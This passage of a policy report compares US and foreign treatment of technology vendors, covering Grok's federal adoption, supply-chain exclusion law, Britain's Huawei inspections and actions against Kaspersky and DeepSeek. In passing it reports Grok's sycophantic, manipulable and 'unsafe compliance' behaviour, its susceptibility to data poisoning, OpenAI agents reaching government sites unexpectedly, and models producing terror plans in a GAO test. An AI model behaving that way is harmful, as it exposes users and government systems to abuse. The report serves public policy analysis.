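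Two people told Wired that GSA had dropped the deal because of Grok's hateful remarks. That is plausible, though Musk had also fallen out publicly with President Trump that summer. GSA itself said that it was still evaluating models and that a model's absence "should not be interpreted as exclusion or a final determination". Its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, had said earlier in August that Grok 3 and Grok 4 would go before a safety board once his staff had tested them.

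The Pentagon was less deterred. About a week after the posts, it chose xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to develop AI for national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Each contract was worth up to $200 million.

### The return of Grok in September 2025

At the end of August, Wired reported on an internal email from Josh Gruenbaum, the head of GSA's purchasing arm. Gruenbaum had told colleagues that the White House wanted xAI back on the schedule, GSA's list of pre-approved vendors, as soon as possible. GSA had removed Kaspersky from the same list in 2017.

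In late September GSA announced an agreement under which each agency could use Grok for 42 cents in total until March 2027. It was the cheapest and longest AI deal GSA had made. xAI promised to provide engineers to help agencies get started and to let agencies upgrade to more expensive versions that would meet federal and military security standards. The announcement did not mention the July posts or include any safety test results.

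Critics argued that the deal broke the administration's own rules. Trump had signed an order that July requiring government AI to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and the Office of Management and Budget had told federal agencies to stop using AI systems whose risks they could not reduce enough. *The US Government's Use of Elon Musk's Grok AI* (Branch, 2025), written for the advocacy group Public Citizen, says that Grok met neither standard. It notes that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed in Senate testimony that Grok's antisemitic answers were the kind of behaviour the order was meant to avoid.

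Branch is a campaigner, and the OMB rules leave much of the judgement to the agencies that want to use a system. Still, this was about as close as a domestic AI model has come to meeting a formal ground for removal because of its behaviour. By February 2026, more than 30 organisations had signed a third letter asking OMB to bar Grok, according to Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*, but OMB did not bar it.

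### What officials warned about

Some of the strongest objections came from inside the government. The public knows about them mostly from The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026), which relies heavily on unnamed sources.

GSA staff wrote a report on Grok's safety problems and circulated it to the agency's senior officials. The staff considered the model too sycophantic and too easy to manipulate. Wilkins reports in *Government Insiders Concerned by Musk's Erratic and Sycophantic Grok Being Deployed* that these concerns reached Ed Forst, who runs GSA. According to the staff report, the failures went beyond unusual cases and reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". The phrase "in unguarded configurations" leaves open the possibility that a version with extra filters would behave acceptably,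 though somebody would have to build and test it.

People who had reviewed Grok for the government also said it was more susceptible than other models to data poisoning, the corruption of a model through the data it learns from. This is a security problem because an adversary could in principle supply the data. The government's AI testing body had raised a similar concern about DeepSeek.

A team under Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's head of responsible AI, questioned in memos to superiors whether Grok met government ethics standards. Johnson left in February 2026, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought, according to people familiar with the matter. During the Biden administration, the Pentagon's AI office had declined to pursue Grok. The office's concerns included weak safeguards, the difficulty of tracing the model's training data, and too little effort by xAI to find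 weaknesses by attacking its own product.

The Wall Street Journal reports that the NSA conducted a classified review of several language models in November 2024 and found that Grok had particular security concerns that others, including Anthropic's Claude, did not. It doesn't say what the concerns were. *Pentagon Clears Musk's Grok for Classified Use Despite Safety Warnings*, an automated news summary from Particle.news, restates this as a judgement that Grok was a higher security risk than Claude, which is a reasonable inference but goes further than the newspaper's wording. The newspaper attributes the finding about data poisoning to more recent testing by people it does not name, not to the NSA.

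The review was also more than a year old by the time the Pentagon approved Grok for classified work, and xAI had released new models in the meantime. An official could fairly have asked for a fresh review before relying on the old one. But the Journal's sources said the old review had put some parts of the Pentagon off using Grok, so it did have an effect for a while.

Some officials saw a use for Grok's faults. They found it good at imitating an adversary, which is helpful in war games.

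### Approval for classified systems

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in January 2026 that xAI's chatbot, Grok, would go live on the Pentagon's networks later that month. At the time, governments and campaigners around the world were protesting that people were using Grok to make sexualised images of others, including children. xAI had responded by limiting image generation and editing to paying users (Michigan Public, *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry*, 2026).

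In February, xAI signed an agreement allowing the military to use Grok in classified systems. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reports that Claude had until then been the only model available in those systems, and that the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic in a dispute over limits on military use. If the Pentagon carried out the threat, it would need a replacement for Claude. xAI had agreed to let the military use Grok for any lawful purpose, a condition that Anthropic refused.

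The warnings came before this decision, according to the Journal's opening lines, quoted in Political Wire's *Agencies Raise Alarms About Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026). Nor did the Pentagon choose Grok because it was thought to be the best model. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, told the Journal that he did not think Grok and Claude were peers in performance across the capabilities the department needed. The terms of use probably mattered more to the Pentagon than the safety reviews or the product's quality.

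Particle.news reports that Forst, who leads GSA, raised his staff's concerns with the White House, and that the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then called xAI. The company replied that it had a separate platform for government and was working on safety fixes. GSA kept Grok on its schedule, and Gruenbaum told the Journal that the agency had followed its procedures.

At about the same time, GSA officials were told to put xAI's logo on USAi. They did so, but the platform still did not offer xAI's model, largely because of safety concerns. When the Journal published its article, the site showed xAI's logo and offered models from Anthropic, Google and Meta.

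In March, Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon had put Grok through its usual testing and whether it had required xAI to address the problems GSA and the NSA had raised. She also asked how the department would protect Grok from data poisoning. She argued that the model's weak safeguards endanger classified systems and military personnel, but she requested safeguards and documents, not the model's withdrawal.

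### Where Grok stands in late 2026

The government has since put Grok to more public use. On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot that answers questions about federal services using about 29,000 government websites. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that it runs on Google's Gemini and Grok. GSA, whose staff had warned about Grok, operates the site.

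For now, the chatbot only answers questions and links to official pages. People will not be able to apply for services through it until 2027. Its first day gave a small example of the domestic remedy. When the Associated Press asked about the 2020 election, the chatbot answered that official sources showed no fraud widespread enough to change the result, which contradicted Trump. It then began refusing political questions while he was still speaking at the launch. Somebody had apparently changed its settings within hours, and the site stayed up.

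It soon became harder to single out Grok. In November the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found that Grok, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini had all produced information that could help someone carry out a terrorist attack (FedScoop, *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, 2026). A rule excluding every model that did this would have excluded the four best-known American models.

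On 25 September, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had interacted with several government websites in unexpected ways, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*. The agents had read public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission sites, as well as Census Bureau data. OpenAI found no sign that they had used the commission's credentials or changed its data. Two weeks earlier, GSA had agreed to supply ChatGPT to agencies at a discount until the end of 2028, according to Will (2026), *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. Because the deal came before the disclosure, it doesn't show how GSA would have weighed the agents' behaviour.

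### Why a government version may not repair a model

The usual remedies for a domestic product are to repair it or to supply a special government version. Both worked fairly well for conventional software because someone could check the result. The NSA could examine the new version of Orion and confirm that the backdoor was gone, and the House could find out which servers Copilot used. xAI offered a similar remedy when it told the White House that it had a separate government platform, but a separate platform mainly solves a data problem. If it runs the same model, its answers will be just as sycophantic. Extra training or filters might help, but officials would have to rely on tests to find out whether they had.

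The warnings about Grok did have some effect. They helped keep it off USAi and discouraged parts of the Pentagon from using it. Particle.news also says that several agencies cut back their everyday use of it. Individual offices made these decisions not to use the product, and none of the decisions bound anyone else.

In 2017 the Acting Secretary of Homeland Security could act on her department's doubts about Kaspersky by issuing an order that every civilian agency had to obey. GSA's AI team could only send its report to its superiors, and Johnson's team could only send memos. The recipients did not have to resolve the concerns before approving Grok. Once the White House wanted the model on the schedule and the Pentagon wanted it on classified networks, officials treated the warnings as one consideration among several and went ahead.

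## How does US law treat foreign and domestic vendors differently?

The staff who warned about Grok had no power to bar it, but their superiors did. American law provides separate powers to exclude vendors, created for different purposes, which differ mainly in what triggers them. Some apply because Congress has named a company, some because a hostile government could control the company, and some because of what somebody might do to or through a product. No general rule exposes foreign vendors to exclusion and protects domestic ones.

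### Powers triggered by a name, a country or a threat

The most direct way to exclude a vendor is an act of Congress that names it. Section 1634 named Kaspersky, Section 889 named Huawei and ZTE, and Section 1532 named DeepSeek. Under such a law, agencies do not decide whether the product is dangerous. Section 889, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts* (2022), opens with "The head of an executive agency may not" and then lists what is prohibited. Congress could write the same kind of law about an American company, within some constitutional limits.

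US law treats foreign and domestic vendors differently for the harshest remedy, a sales ban. The Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's sales in 2024 under a 2019 executive order. The order lets the department block a transaction only if the technology comes from someone whom a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over, and only if the transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk. At the time of the ban, the department's regulations listed China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Maduro government in Venezuela as foreign adversaries. Commerce cannot use this power against an American company with no such ties, however badly its products fail, so it could not have stopped SolarWinds from selling to private customers after the 2020 attack.

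The Department of Homeland Security needs only a reasonable suspicion of risk to issue a directive to civilian agencies, regardless of the vendor's name or country. It applied this threshold to both Kaspersky and SolarWinds. The Kaspersky order was the first binding operational directive to remove a product from the federal supply chain, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018* (2018), the committee report on the FASCSA bill. The department doesn't have to show that it has exhausted milder options first, so it is hard to argue that the law prevented a permanent order against SolarWinds' Orion or Ivanti's gateways.

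### Two definitions of supply chain risk

Section 3252 and FASCSA's Section 4713 apply when there is a risk of a certain kind of act. Section 3252, in Title 10 of the U.S. Code (Armed Forces), lets the Secretary of Defense and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force exclude a supplier from purchases for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, weapons and military command. Section 4713 gives the head of any executive agency a similar power that covers information technology generally. The D.C. Circuit set out Section 4713's definition of supply chain risk in full in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and its wording differs in several places from Section 3252's older definition.

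| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who acts** | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| **What they might do** | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| **At what stage** | From design and manufacturing to operation and maintenance | The same stages, plus disposal and retirement |
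| **To what** | A national security system | Covered information technology, including software, cloud services and telecoms equipment |
| **With what effect** | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" how the system works | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how the product works, or the information on it |

Neither definition mentions where the vendor comes from. Section 3252 requires an adversary, but the adversary doesn't have to be the vendor. Russia's foreign intelligence service did almost exactly what the definition describes to Orion, a product of the Texas company SolarWinds. If Orion ran on a national security system, the Secretary of Defense could at least have considered using Section 3252 against it.

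Congress did not define "adversary" in Section 3252. The term clearly covers hostile governments. A federal judge's March 2026 description of the supply chain label, in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, also included terrorists "and other hostile actors". The Anthropic litigation raised the question of whether a company that quarrels with the Pentagon could count as an adversary.

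The verbs matter as much as the actor, because sabotage and "maliciously" introducing a function are both deliberate acts, and an engineer's honest mistake is neither. The closing phrases are looser. To "otherwise manipulate" a product could mean something much less sinister than sabotage, or it could be read in light of the words before it and cover only hostile acts. An official who wants to exclude a product for carelessness alone would have to rely on the looser reading or argue that the product's flaws give someone else the opportunity for sabotage.

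Section 4713 also covers more ordinary government work. It could apply to a chatbot that answers the public's questions about federal benefits, whereas Section 3252 doesn't because the chatbot isn't a national security system. Section 4713's added words about extracting data fit the worry about DeepSeek's app, which could send an agency's documents to China without damaging anything.

### The threats Congress had in mind

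Congress gave the Defense Department its supply chain powers in 2011. In 2018 the White House proposed giving civilian agencies the same powers, according to ExecutiveGov's *White House Proposes Legislation to Address Federal Civilian IT Supply Chain Risks*. That June, Senators Claire McCaskill and James Lankford introduced the bill that became law in December as FASCSA. Lankford's *Senators Lankford and McCaskill Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Safeguard National Security* says they introduced it "in the aftermath of national security issues" with Kaspersky and ZTE.

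The committee report gives Kaspersky, Huawei and ZTE as its examples of the danger. It quotes FBI advice from 2016 that agencies should find out which country a service provider is in, what ties it has to that country's government and what local law would let that government demand. It also quotes the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, on the danger of letting companies "beholden to foreign governments" into American telecoms networks. The committee thought the response to Kaspersky showed that the US government had no common way of handling such cases.

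The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* describes both statutes as responses to threats from foreign adversaries. That is a fair account of why Congress acted, but the text of FASCSA covers more than foreign adversaries. The committee wrote of "hostile nation states and other bad actors" and quoted experts who worried about both corporate and state espionage. The older definition was already law when Congress wrote FASCSA, so lawmakers could have copied its phrase "an adversary", but they chose "any person" instead. Legislators often write a law more broadly than the scandal that prompted it because they expect the next case to be different.

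There is disagreement over how much weight the history should carry relative to the text. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that Congress's account of the threats deserves more weight than the dictionary definitions the appeals court relied on.

### What officials must do before using these powers

Before excluding a company under Section 3252, the Secretary must consult procurement officials or others with relevant knowledge. The Secretary must then find in writing that national security requires the exclusion to reduce supply chain risk, and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The Secretary must also send Congress a notice that summarises the risk assessment, lists the less intrusive measures the department considered and explains why it rejected them. Section 3252 does not require the department to tell the company about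 the proposed exclusion or give it a chance to respond.

The Secretary may also keep the reasons secret after finding that disclosing them would be riskier than withholding them. In that case, the company can't challenge the exclusion in a bid protest, the usual way to contest a federal purchasing decision, and the statute also bars review in federal court. According to Lawfare, constitutional claims may survive because the bar doesn't mention them. The standard *Notice of Supply Chain Risk* (2022) in defence contracts gives bidders only a general warning that the government may consider non-public information.

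Section 4713 gives the company a limited chance to respond. The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer must jointly recommend the action on the basis of a risk assessment. The agency then notifies the company, discloses as much of its reasoning as national security allows, and gives it 30 days to reply. The agency head can make the written findings and notify Congress only after these steps. The findings are essentially the same as those under Section 3252. If an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, the agency head can exclude the company first and hear from it afterwards.

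An excluded company has 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington. The judges can overturn the exclusion if it is arbitrary, unconstitutional, procedurally defective or poorly supported by the record. But they may read classified evidence that the company never sees.

The requirement to consider less intrusive measures applies to foreign and domestic vendors alike, but it probably contributes much to the difference in how they are treated. An agency with a faulty American product can usually demand a patch, restrict what the product connects to or add terms to the contract, and an official who wanted to exclude the vendor would have to explain why these measures were not enough. For Kaspersky, the Commerce Department, acting under a different power, considered Swiss servers and staffing changes and concluded that nothing would put the company beyond the Russian government's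 reach. An official can much more easily write that milder measures are unavailable when the problem is a foreign government's legal power than when it is bad code.

The phrase "not reasonably available" still leaves room for judgement. An official who had seen a vendor's repairs fail several times could reasonably decide that another repair was not a real alternative. Finding a risk also does not automatically lead to exclusion. The U.S. Code makes agency heads responsible for assessing supply chain risks and then "avoiding, mitigating, accepting, or transferring" them. An agency can therefore lawfully accept a known risk, which is roughly the choice FedRAMP left to agencies when it approved Microsoft's cloud with a warning attached.

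### How debarment compares

A contractor facing debarment has more opportunity to contest it. The agency must tell the company why it proposes to debar it, and the company has 30 days to respond. If the two sides genuinely disagree about the facts, and no conviction or civil judgment has already settled them, the company can appear with a lawyer, present witnesses and question the agency's witnesses. The agency must show that the grounds for debarment are more likely true than not. Debarment normally lasts no more than three years. Suspension is quicker because an agency can impose it before hearing objections, but it is meant to be temporary.

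These rules have constitutional backing. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) relies on *Old Dominion Dairy Products v. Secretary of Defense* (1980), in which a milk supplier lost military contracts because officials had privately concluded that it lacked integrity. The appeals court in Washington held that the government may not effectively shut a company out of government work on such grounds without telling it the charges and letting it respond.

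A company doesn't lose that kind of protection because it is foreign-owned. In 2014 the same court ruled for Ralls, a Chinese-owned American company that President Obama had ordered to give up several wind farm projects for security reasons. The court held that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let the company rebut it.

Section 4713 and debarment look fairly similar on paper, since both give the company 30 days to respond. In practice, they differ in how the company can defend itself. A company accused of fraud can show that it did not commit the fraud, or that it has dismissed the people who did, whereas a company accused of presenting a supply chain risk has to argue about what somebody might do in the future, possibly against evidence it hasn't seen. Kaspersky had this problem in 2017, under a different legal power.

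### FASCSA before 2026

FASCSA provides a second route to exclusion through the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency committee chaired by the Office of Management and Budget. The council can recommend that the government exclude a supplier from new contracts or remove its products from existing systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the military and most national security systems, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. If all three issue the same order, the exclusion covers the whole government.

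The first public order came nearly seven years later, in September 2025, when the Director of National Intelligence published one against Acronis AG, a Swiss cybersecurity company that the Council on Foreign Relations describes as having Russian ties. Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) reports that the order took effect on 11 July, covers intelligence agency contracts and the systems that handle especially sensitive intelligence, and has no end date. The responsible official must still review it every year.

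The Acronis order contains no reason for the exclusion, according to LexBlog. Anthropic's brief quotes Russian officials praising Acronis for doing "a lot for" Russia, but Anthropic is a litigant with an interest in making Acronis look as different from itself as possible. Acronis is Swiss, and Switzerland is not on the list of foreign adversaries, so the case at least shows officials using FASCSA against a company from outside the listed countries.

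Nobody had publicly used Section 4713 itself before 2026, as far as Anthropic could establish. Agencies may have used either route in secret, and Section 3252 in particular allows a good deal of secrecy. Still, a law that applied to "any person", foreign or domestic, had produced one public exclusion in seven years, and its target was a foreign firm with alleged links to Russia.

### Punishment and prevention in the Kaspersky and Huawei cases

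When Congress names a company in a law, the company's main constitutional argument is that the law is a bill of attainder, a law that punishes someone without a trial. The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, but a law that singles out a company counts as one only if it also punishes the company. To decide whether it does, courts ask whether the burden resembles historical punishments, whether the law reasonably serves a purpose other than punishment, and whether the record shows that legislators meant to punish.

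Kaspersky argued that Section 1634 labeled it disloyal and barred it from government business, much as older laws had barred suspected subversives from certain jobs. A district judge dismissed the case in May 2018, and the appeals court in Washington upheld the dismissal that November. Judge Tatel's opinion treated the ban as a precaution with an obvious purpose other than punishment, which was to protect federal computers from Russian intrusion. He found the ban a reasonable way to do so, even if Congress could have chosen a less severe one. Kaspersky's separate challenge to the 2017 directive failed because Section 1634 would have kept its products out even if the company had won.

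Huawei made a similar argument about Section 889 in the Eastern District of Texas, where its American subsidiary has its headquarters. Section 889 was the harsher law, since it also applied to contractors that used Huawei equipment. Judge Amos Mazzant ruled against Huawei in February 2020. He held that the law was preventive and that Huawei had no constitutional right to do business with the federal government. He also rejected claims that Congress had denied the company due process and had taken over the work of the courts and the executive. R Street's *Broadening the Lens on Supply Chain Security in the Cyber Domain* (2019) had already noted that Huawei was following the same course as Kaspersky.

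Both companies could still sell to willing private customers under these laws, which made it easier to argue that the laws were not punishment. Kaspersky lost that right in 2024 through a Commerce Department order. The ban on bills of attainder was little help against the order because it restrains only legislatures.

The reasoning in these cases would apply quite easily to an American vendor, because neither court upheld the law on the ground that the company was foreign. Congress has also cut off a domestic organisation by name. In 2009 it barred federal money from going to ACORN, a network of American community groups, and a federal appeals court in New York upheld the ban the following year. Lawmakers who wanted to exclude an American AI model could not cite a hostile government's control over the vendor, so they would need another believable preventive purpose. A record of serious security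 failures might provide one.

### How much of the pattern the law explains

US law mostly leaves agencies free to drop American products, so it is probably not the main reason those products stay in use. Anthropic's brief lists the ordinary powers available to any agency. An agency can end a contract for convenience, which requires only that termination be "in the Government's interest", or for cause if the supplier breaks the terms. It can also order work to stop, negotiate a subcontractor's removal, or refuse a new contract to a company whose record or ethics it finds unsatisfactory. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which struck down the Pentagon's use of Section 3252 against Anthropic, described the department as "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

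These ordinary powers have limits. Federal competition rules generally entitle a qualified company to bid, so an agency that refuses to consider one risks a bid protest. An agency that ends a contract for convenience normally pays for the work already done and some of the costs of stopping. A decision by the Department of Education doesn't bind the Treasury, and neither agency can easily find out whether a contractor is using the same product. The supply chain powers exist partly to avoid these problems, but using them requires written findings and notices and may lead to a lawsuit.

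Formally excluding a domestic vendor is harder than excluding a foreign one, because the supporting record is harder to write and the company is likely to have the money and lawyers to contest the decision. An official who can solve the problem by letting a contract lapse has little reason to attempt a formal exclusion. This would account for some of the difference in publicly recorded exclusions even if officials worried equally about foreign and domestic products.

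The law does not explain why agencies so often kept buying from domestic vendors. No statute required GSA to put Grok on its schedule or the Pentagon to allow it on classified systems. The Pentagon's AI office declined to pursue Grok during the Biden administration, and to do so it did not need to find that xAI was a supply chain risk, notify Congress or give the company 30 days to reply.

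## Do other governments draw the same line?

If American law explained the pattern, governments with other laws should treat vendors differently. Britain used to do so. It let Huawei equipment into its phone and broadband networks for more than 15 years and treated the company much as Washington has treated Microsoft. British officials found serious faults, demanded repairs and let customers keep buying.

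### How Britain inspected Huawei's code

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned it, but the British intelligence agency GCHQ oversaw its work, later through its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Its staff of about 40 needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. From 2014 an oversight board, with members from government, the telecoms industry and Huawei, supervised the centre and reported on its findings every year.

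The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering. The centre had evaluated 39 products in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators. Many were elementary, such as default passwords and weak encryption, and some serious ones had survived from earlier versions. Huawei proposed to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, which the board considered only an initial budget for "as yet unspecified activities".

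The inspectors also struggled to confirm that they were reading the right code. Programmers write source code, and a machine translates it into the version that runs on the equipment. To check that the two matched, the centre tried to build the running version itself from Huawei's source code. Huawei's build process was so disorderly that the centre could not do this at any useful scale in 2018, though by the end of 2019 it had succeeded for eight builds.

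The NCSC believed that poor engineering, not Chinese state interference, had caused the defects, and warned that many kinds of attacker could exploit them. It was judging only the faults the centre had found, so it could not rule out a backdoor that the centre had missed, especially while inspectors could not confirm that the code they read was the code running in the networks.

In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in broadband equipment, and operators had to take "extraordinary action" to contain the risk. Huawei's fix introduced another major problem. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), the NCSC then required Huawei to rewrite the code completely and redesign the product's security, but the equipment could stay. That year the centre also delayed giving Huawei the full details of a flaw of national significance, so that people in Britain could deal with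 it first. British officials were willing to rely on Huawei for repairs but evidently did not want it to get early details of a serious weakness in their networks.

Nobody knows how Huawei's code compared with its competitors', because no other supplier had a centre like this one. *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that Britain may have scrutinised Huawei's technology more closely than any other provider's.

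### Limits in January 2020, removal in July

On 28 January 2020 the NCSC (2020) published its criteria for a "high risk vendor". Some concern the company, such as the quality of its engineering and its ability to keep supplying British operators. Others concern the state where it has its headquarters or main operations. Officials ask how much influence that state has over the vendor, whether the state has cyber forces that might attack Britain, and whether it could use its security laws to direct the vendor in ways that conflict with British law. The NCSC told operators not to assume that all high risk vendors were Chinese.

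Huawei did badly on both sets of criteria, but it got limits instead of a ban. Operators were to keep it out of sensitive government networks and out of the network core, which handles functions such as checking users' identities and routing their traffic. Elsewhere in new 5G and fibre networks, its share could be up to 35%. The NCSC chose that figure to balance the danger from Huawei against the danger of depending on too few suppliers.

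Then, in May 2020, the United States barred companies anywhere in the world from supplying Huawei with chips it had designed if they were made with American technology, unless the companies had a licence. The NCSC expected Huawei either to fit other companies' chips into products not designed for them or to develop chips without American tools, which it called a "truly Herculean task". Inspectors would then have to examine unfamiliar products built in a hurry with unknown tools. Huawei might also be unable to send equipment to the inspection centre, because the centre belonged to its British subsidiary, which was on the US sanctions list.

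On 14 July ministers reversed their decision. The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020) announced a ban on buying new Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December 2020 and the removal of all Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027. The operators BT and Vodafone had warned that they would need at least five years to remove it, according to ITPro's *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn*.

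Even then, the NCSC advised against stripping Huawei out of every network, because the disruption would have been riskier than leaving the equipment in place. It also let operators keep buying Huawei's fibre broadband equipment for a transitional period, because Nokia was the only other major supplier and the NCSC thought relying on one company would be worse. It wrote that "in almost any other circumstance" it would have recommended excluding Huawei from new fibre equipment too.

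The policy became legally binding in October 2022, when the UK government sent directions to 35 operators. *Huawei legal notices issued* (UK government, 2022) lists the deadlines. Two deadlines, at the end of 2025 and the end of 2027, had not yet passed when a minister updated Parliament (Bryant, *Huawei*, 2024).

### What changed Britain's mind

According to the official account, the decisive change that got Huawei removed was that Britain could no longer count on being able to inspect what the company would sell it. Neither the defects nor Chinese control had been enough alone. The NCSC had known about the defects for years and had responded to the worst by ordering a rewrite of the code. British officials had always considered Huawei a higher risk, and they knew about China's 2017 intelligence law when they allowed the company its 35% in January 2020.

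Control still mattered, because it was the reason Britain needed the inspections. The UK government's *Proposals to issue a designation notice and designated vendor direction for Huawei* (2022) gives six reasons, to be taken together. They begin with Chinese control and Chinese law, then cover poor engineering, the sanctions and the danger of national dependence. The sixth is that these risks together far exceeded those from other vendors. Huawei replied that the government had no evidence that its products were worse than its competitors', and that rules for the whole industry would deal with the same risks. The point about quality had some force, because the competitors had undergone so little inspection, but it did not address the concerns about Chinese control and law.

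The official account may also be incomplete. Segal, of the Council on Foreign Relations, says the reversal came amid American pressure, the pandemic and China's crackdown in Hong Kong. The oversight board, whose members probably knew Huawei's engineering better than anyone else outside the company, had no input into the decision. Britain also isn't a fully independent test, because its own policy had been to manage Huawei, and American sanctions made that much harder.

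### Germany and Kaspersky

Germany acted against Kaspersky four and a half years after the United States did. On 15 March 2022, less than three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, 2022) warned against using the company's antivirus software. It said that a Russian manufacturer could carry out attacks itself, that the state could force it to, or that someone could spy on it or use its products against its customers without its knowledge.

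The last of these could happen to any vendor, and it happened to SolarWinds. The other two set Kaspersky apart, along with the deep access that antivirus software needs. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2022) noted that the BSI issued its warning without proof of a concrete threat from the products, and that there were no rules on how organisations should respond to it. The warning was therefore weaker than the American removal order of 2017, though the reasoning was very similar.

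Kaspersky (2022) objected that the BSI's decision was "made on political grounds" and did not rest on a technical assessment of its products. Kaspersky was largely right about the technical side, since its ties to Russia had not changed between January and March 2022 and nobody had announced a new flaw in its software. But the danger the BSI described depended on what Russia might do, and Russia had just invaded Ukraine, which Germany supported. German courts refused to stop the warning that spring.

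### DeepSeek: privacy in Italy, security elsewhere

In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority restricted DeepSeek on privacy grounds, ordering the company to stop processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The same authority had acted against an American product, ChatGPT, in March 2023. It allowed ChatGPT back about a month later, after OpenAI made changes, an option that privacy law also gave DeepSeek.

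Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government use on security grounds. In early 2025 the Australian government ordered its agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, calling them an unacceptable security risk, and Taiwan's digital ministry told public bodies not to use them, citing the danger of information leaking to China. Neither government told DeepSeek what it could fix to end the ban.

The Czech cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, has given the fullest public reasoning. Its *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025), issued on 9 July, cites Chinese laws that require companies to assist the intelligence services and to report newly found security flaws to the state within two days. It also describes a Chinese hacking campaign against the Czech foreign ministry and lists ordinary defects in DeepSeek's mobile apps, such as outdated encryption and data sent unencrypted.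 The government banned DeepSeek's products from official devices at the same time, according to The Record's *DeepSeek a threat to national security, warns Czech cyber agency*.

NÚKIB, the Czech cybersecurity agency, exempted DeepSeek's openly published models if an organisation runs them on its own machines with no connection to the company's servers. Czech officials were mainly worried about data going to China, and they did not object to a Chinese model if no data went there. They could be underestimating the risk of a hidden backdoor, but their exemption matches the evidence they published. The American civilian order of 2026, by contrast, covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek".

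By April 2025, NÚKIB counted ten countries and territories with measures against DeepSeek, including India, South Korea, Canada and Norway. It argued that such a varied group must have been responding to an objective risk. But nearly all of them are American allies or have serious disputes with China of their own, so the group is less varied than it looks. Still, the concern extends well beyond the United States.

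Two months later the agency stopped singling out companies. NÚKIB's *Warning* (2025) of 3 September concerns transfers of data to China and remote administration of equipment from China. The same concerns would apply to a Czech manufacturer that let engineers in Shanghai control its devices, and might apply less to a Chinese manufacturer that kept its data and device administration in Prague.

### When American vendors are the foreign ones

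China has applied similar reasoning to American companies. In May 2023 its internet regulator announced that products from Micron, an American maker of memory chips, had failed a security review, and it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. It said the products had serious security problems but did not publicly identify them. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that official guidelines would phase Intel and AMD processors out of government computers. In January 2026 Reuters reported that the authorities had told Chinese companies to stop using security software from American and Israeli firms, including Palo Alto Networks and Check Point, for fear that it could send confidential information abroad.

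An American official could have given that last reason for excluding Kaspersky. But China has also wanted for years to build up its own chip and software industries, and each of these measures helps Chinese suppliers, so it is hard to tell how much of the motive was security. Earlier, in 2014, Chinese media reported that the government had dropped the American company Symantec and the Russian company Kaspersky from its list of approved antivirus suppliers, leaving only Chinese firms. Russia was hardly China's adversary, which suggests that in that case China was excluding foreign suppliers in general, not only those from rival countries.

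European governments are in a more awkward position because the vendors they worry about are based in an allied country. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee the company would never hand French citizens' data to the US government without French approval. The previous month, the Associated Press had reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to his Microsoft email after President Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had cut off services to the court. The two episodes raised fears that a foreign government could access data or have a service withdrawn, the same fears American officials had about Kaspersky.

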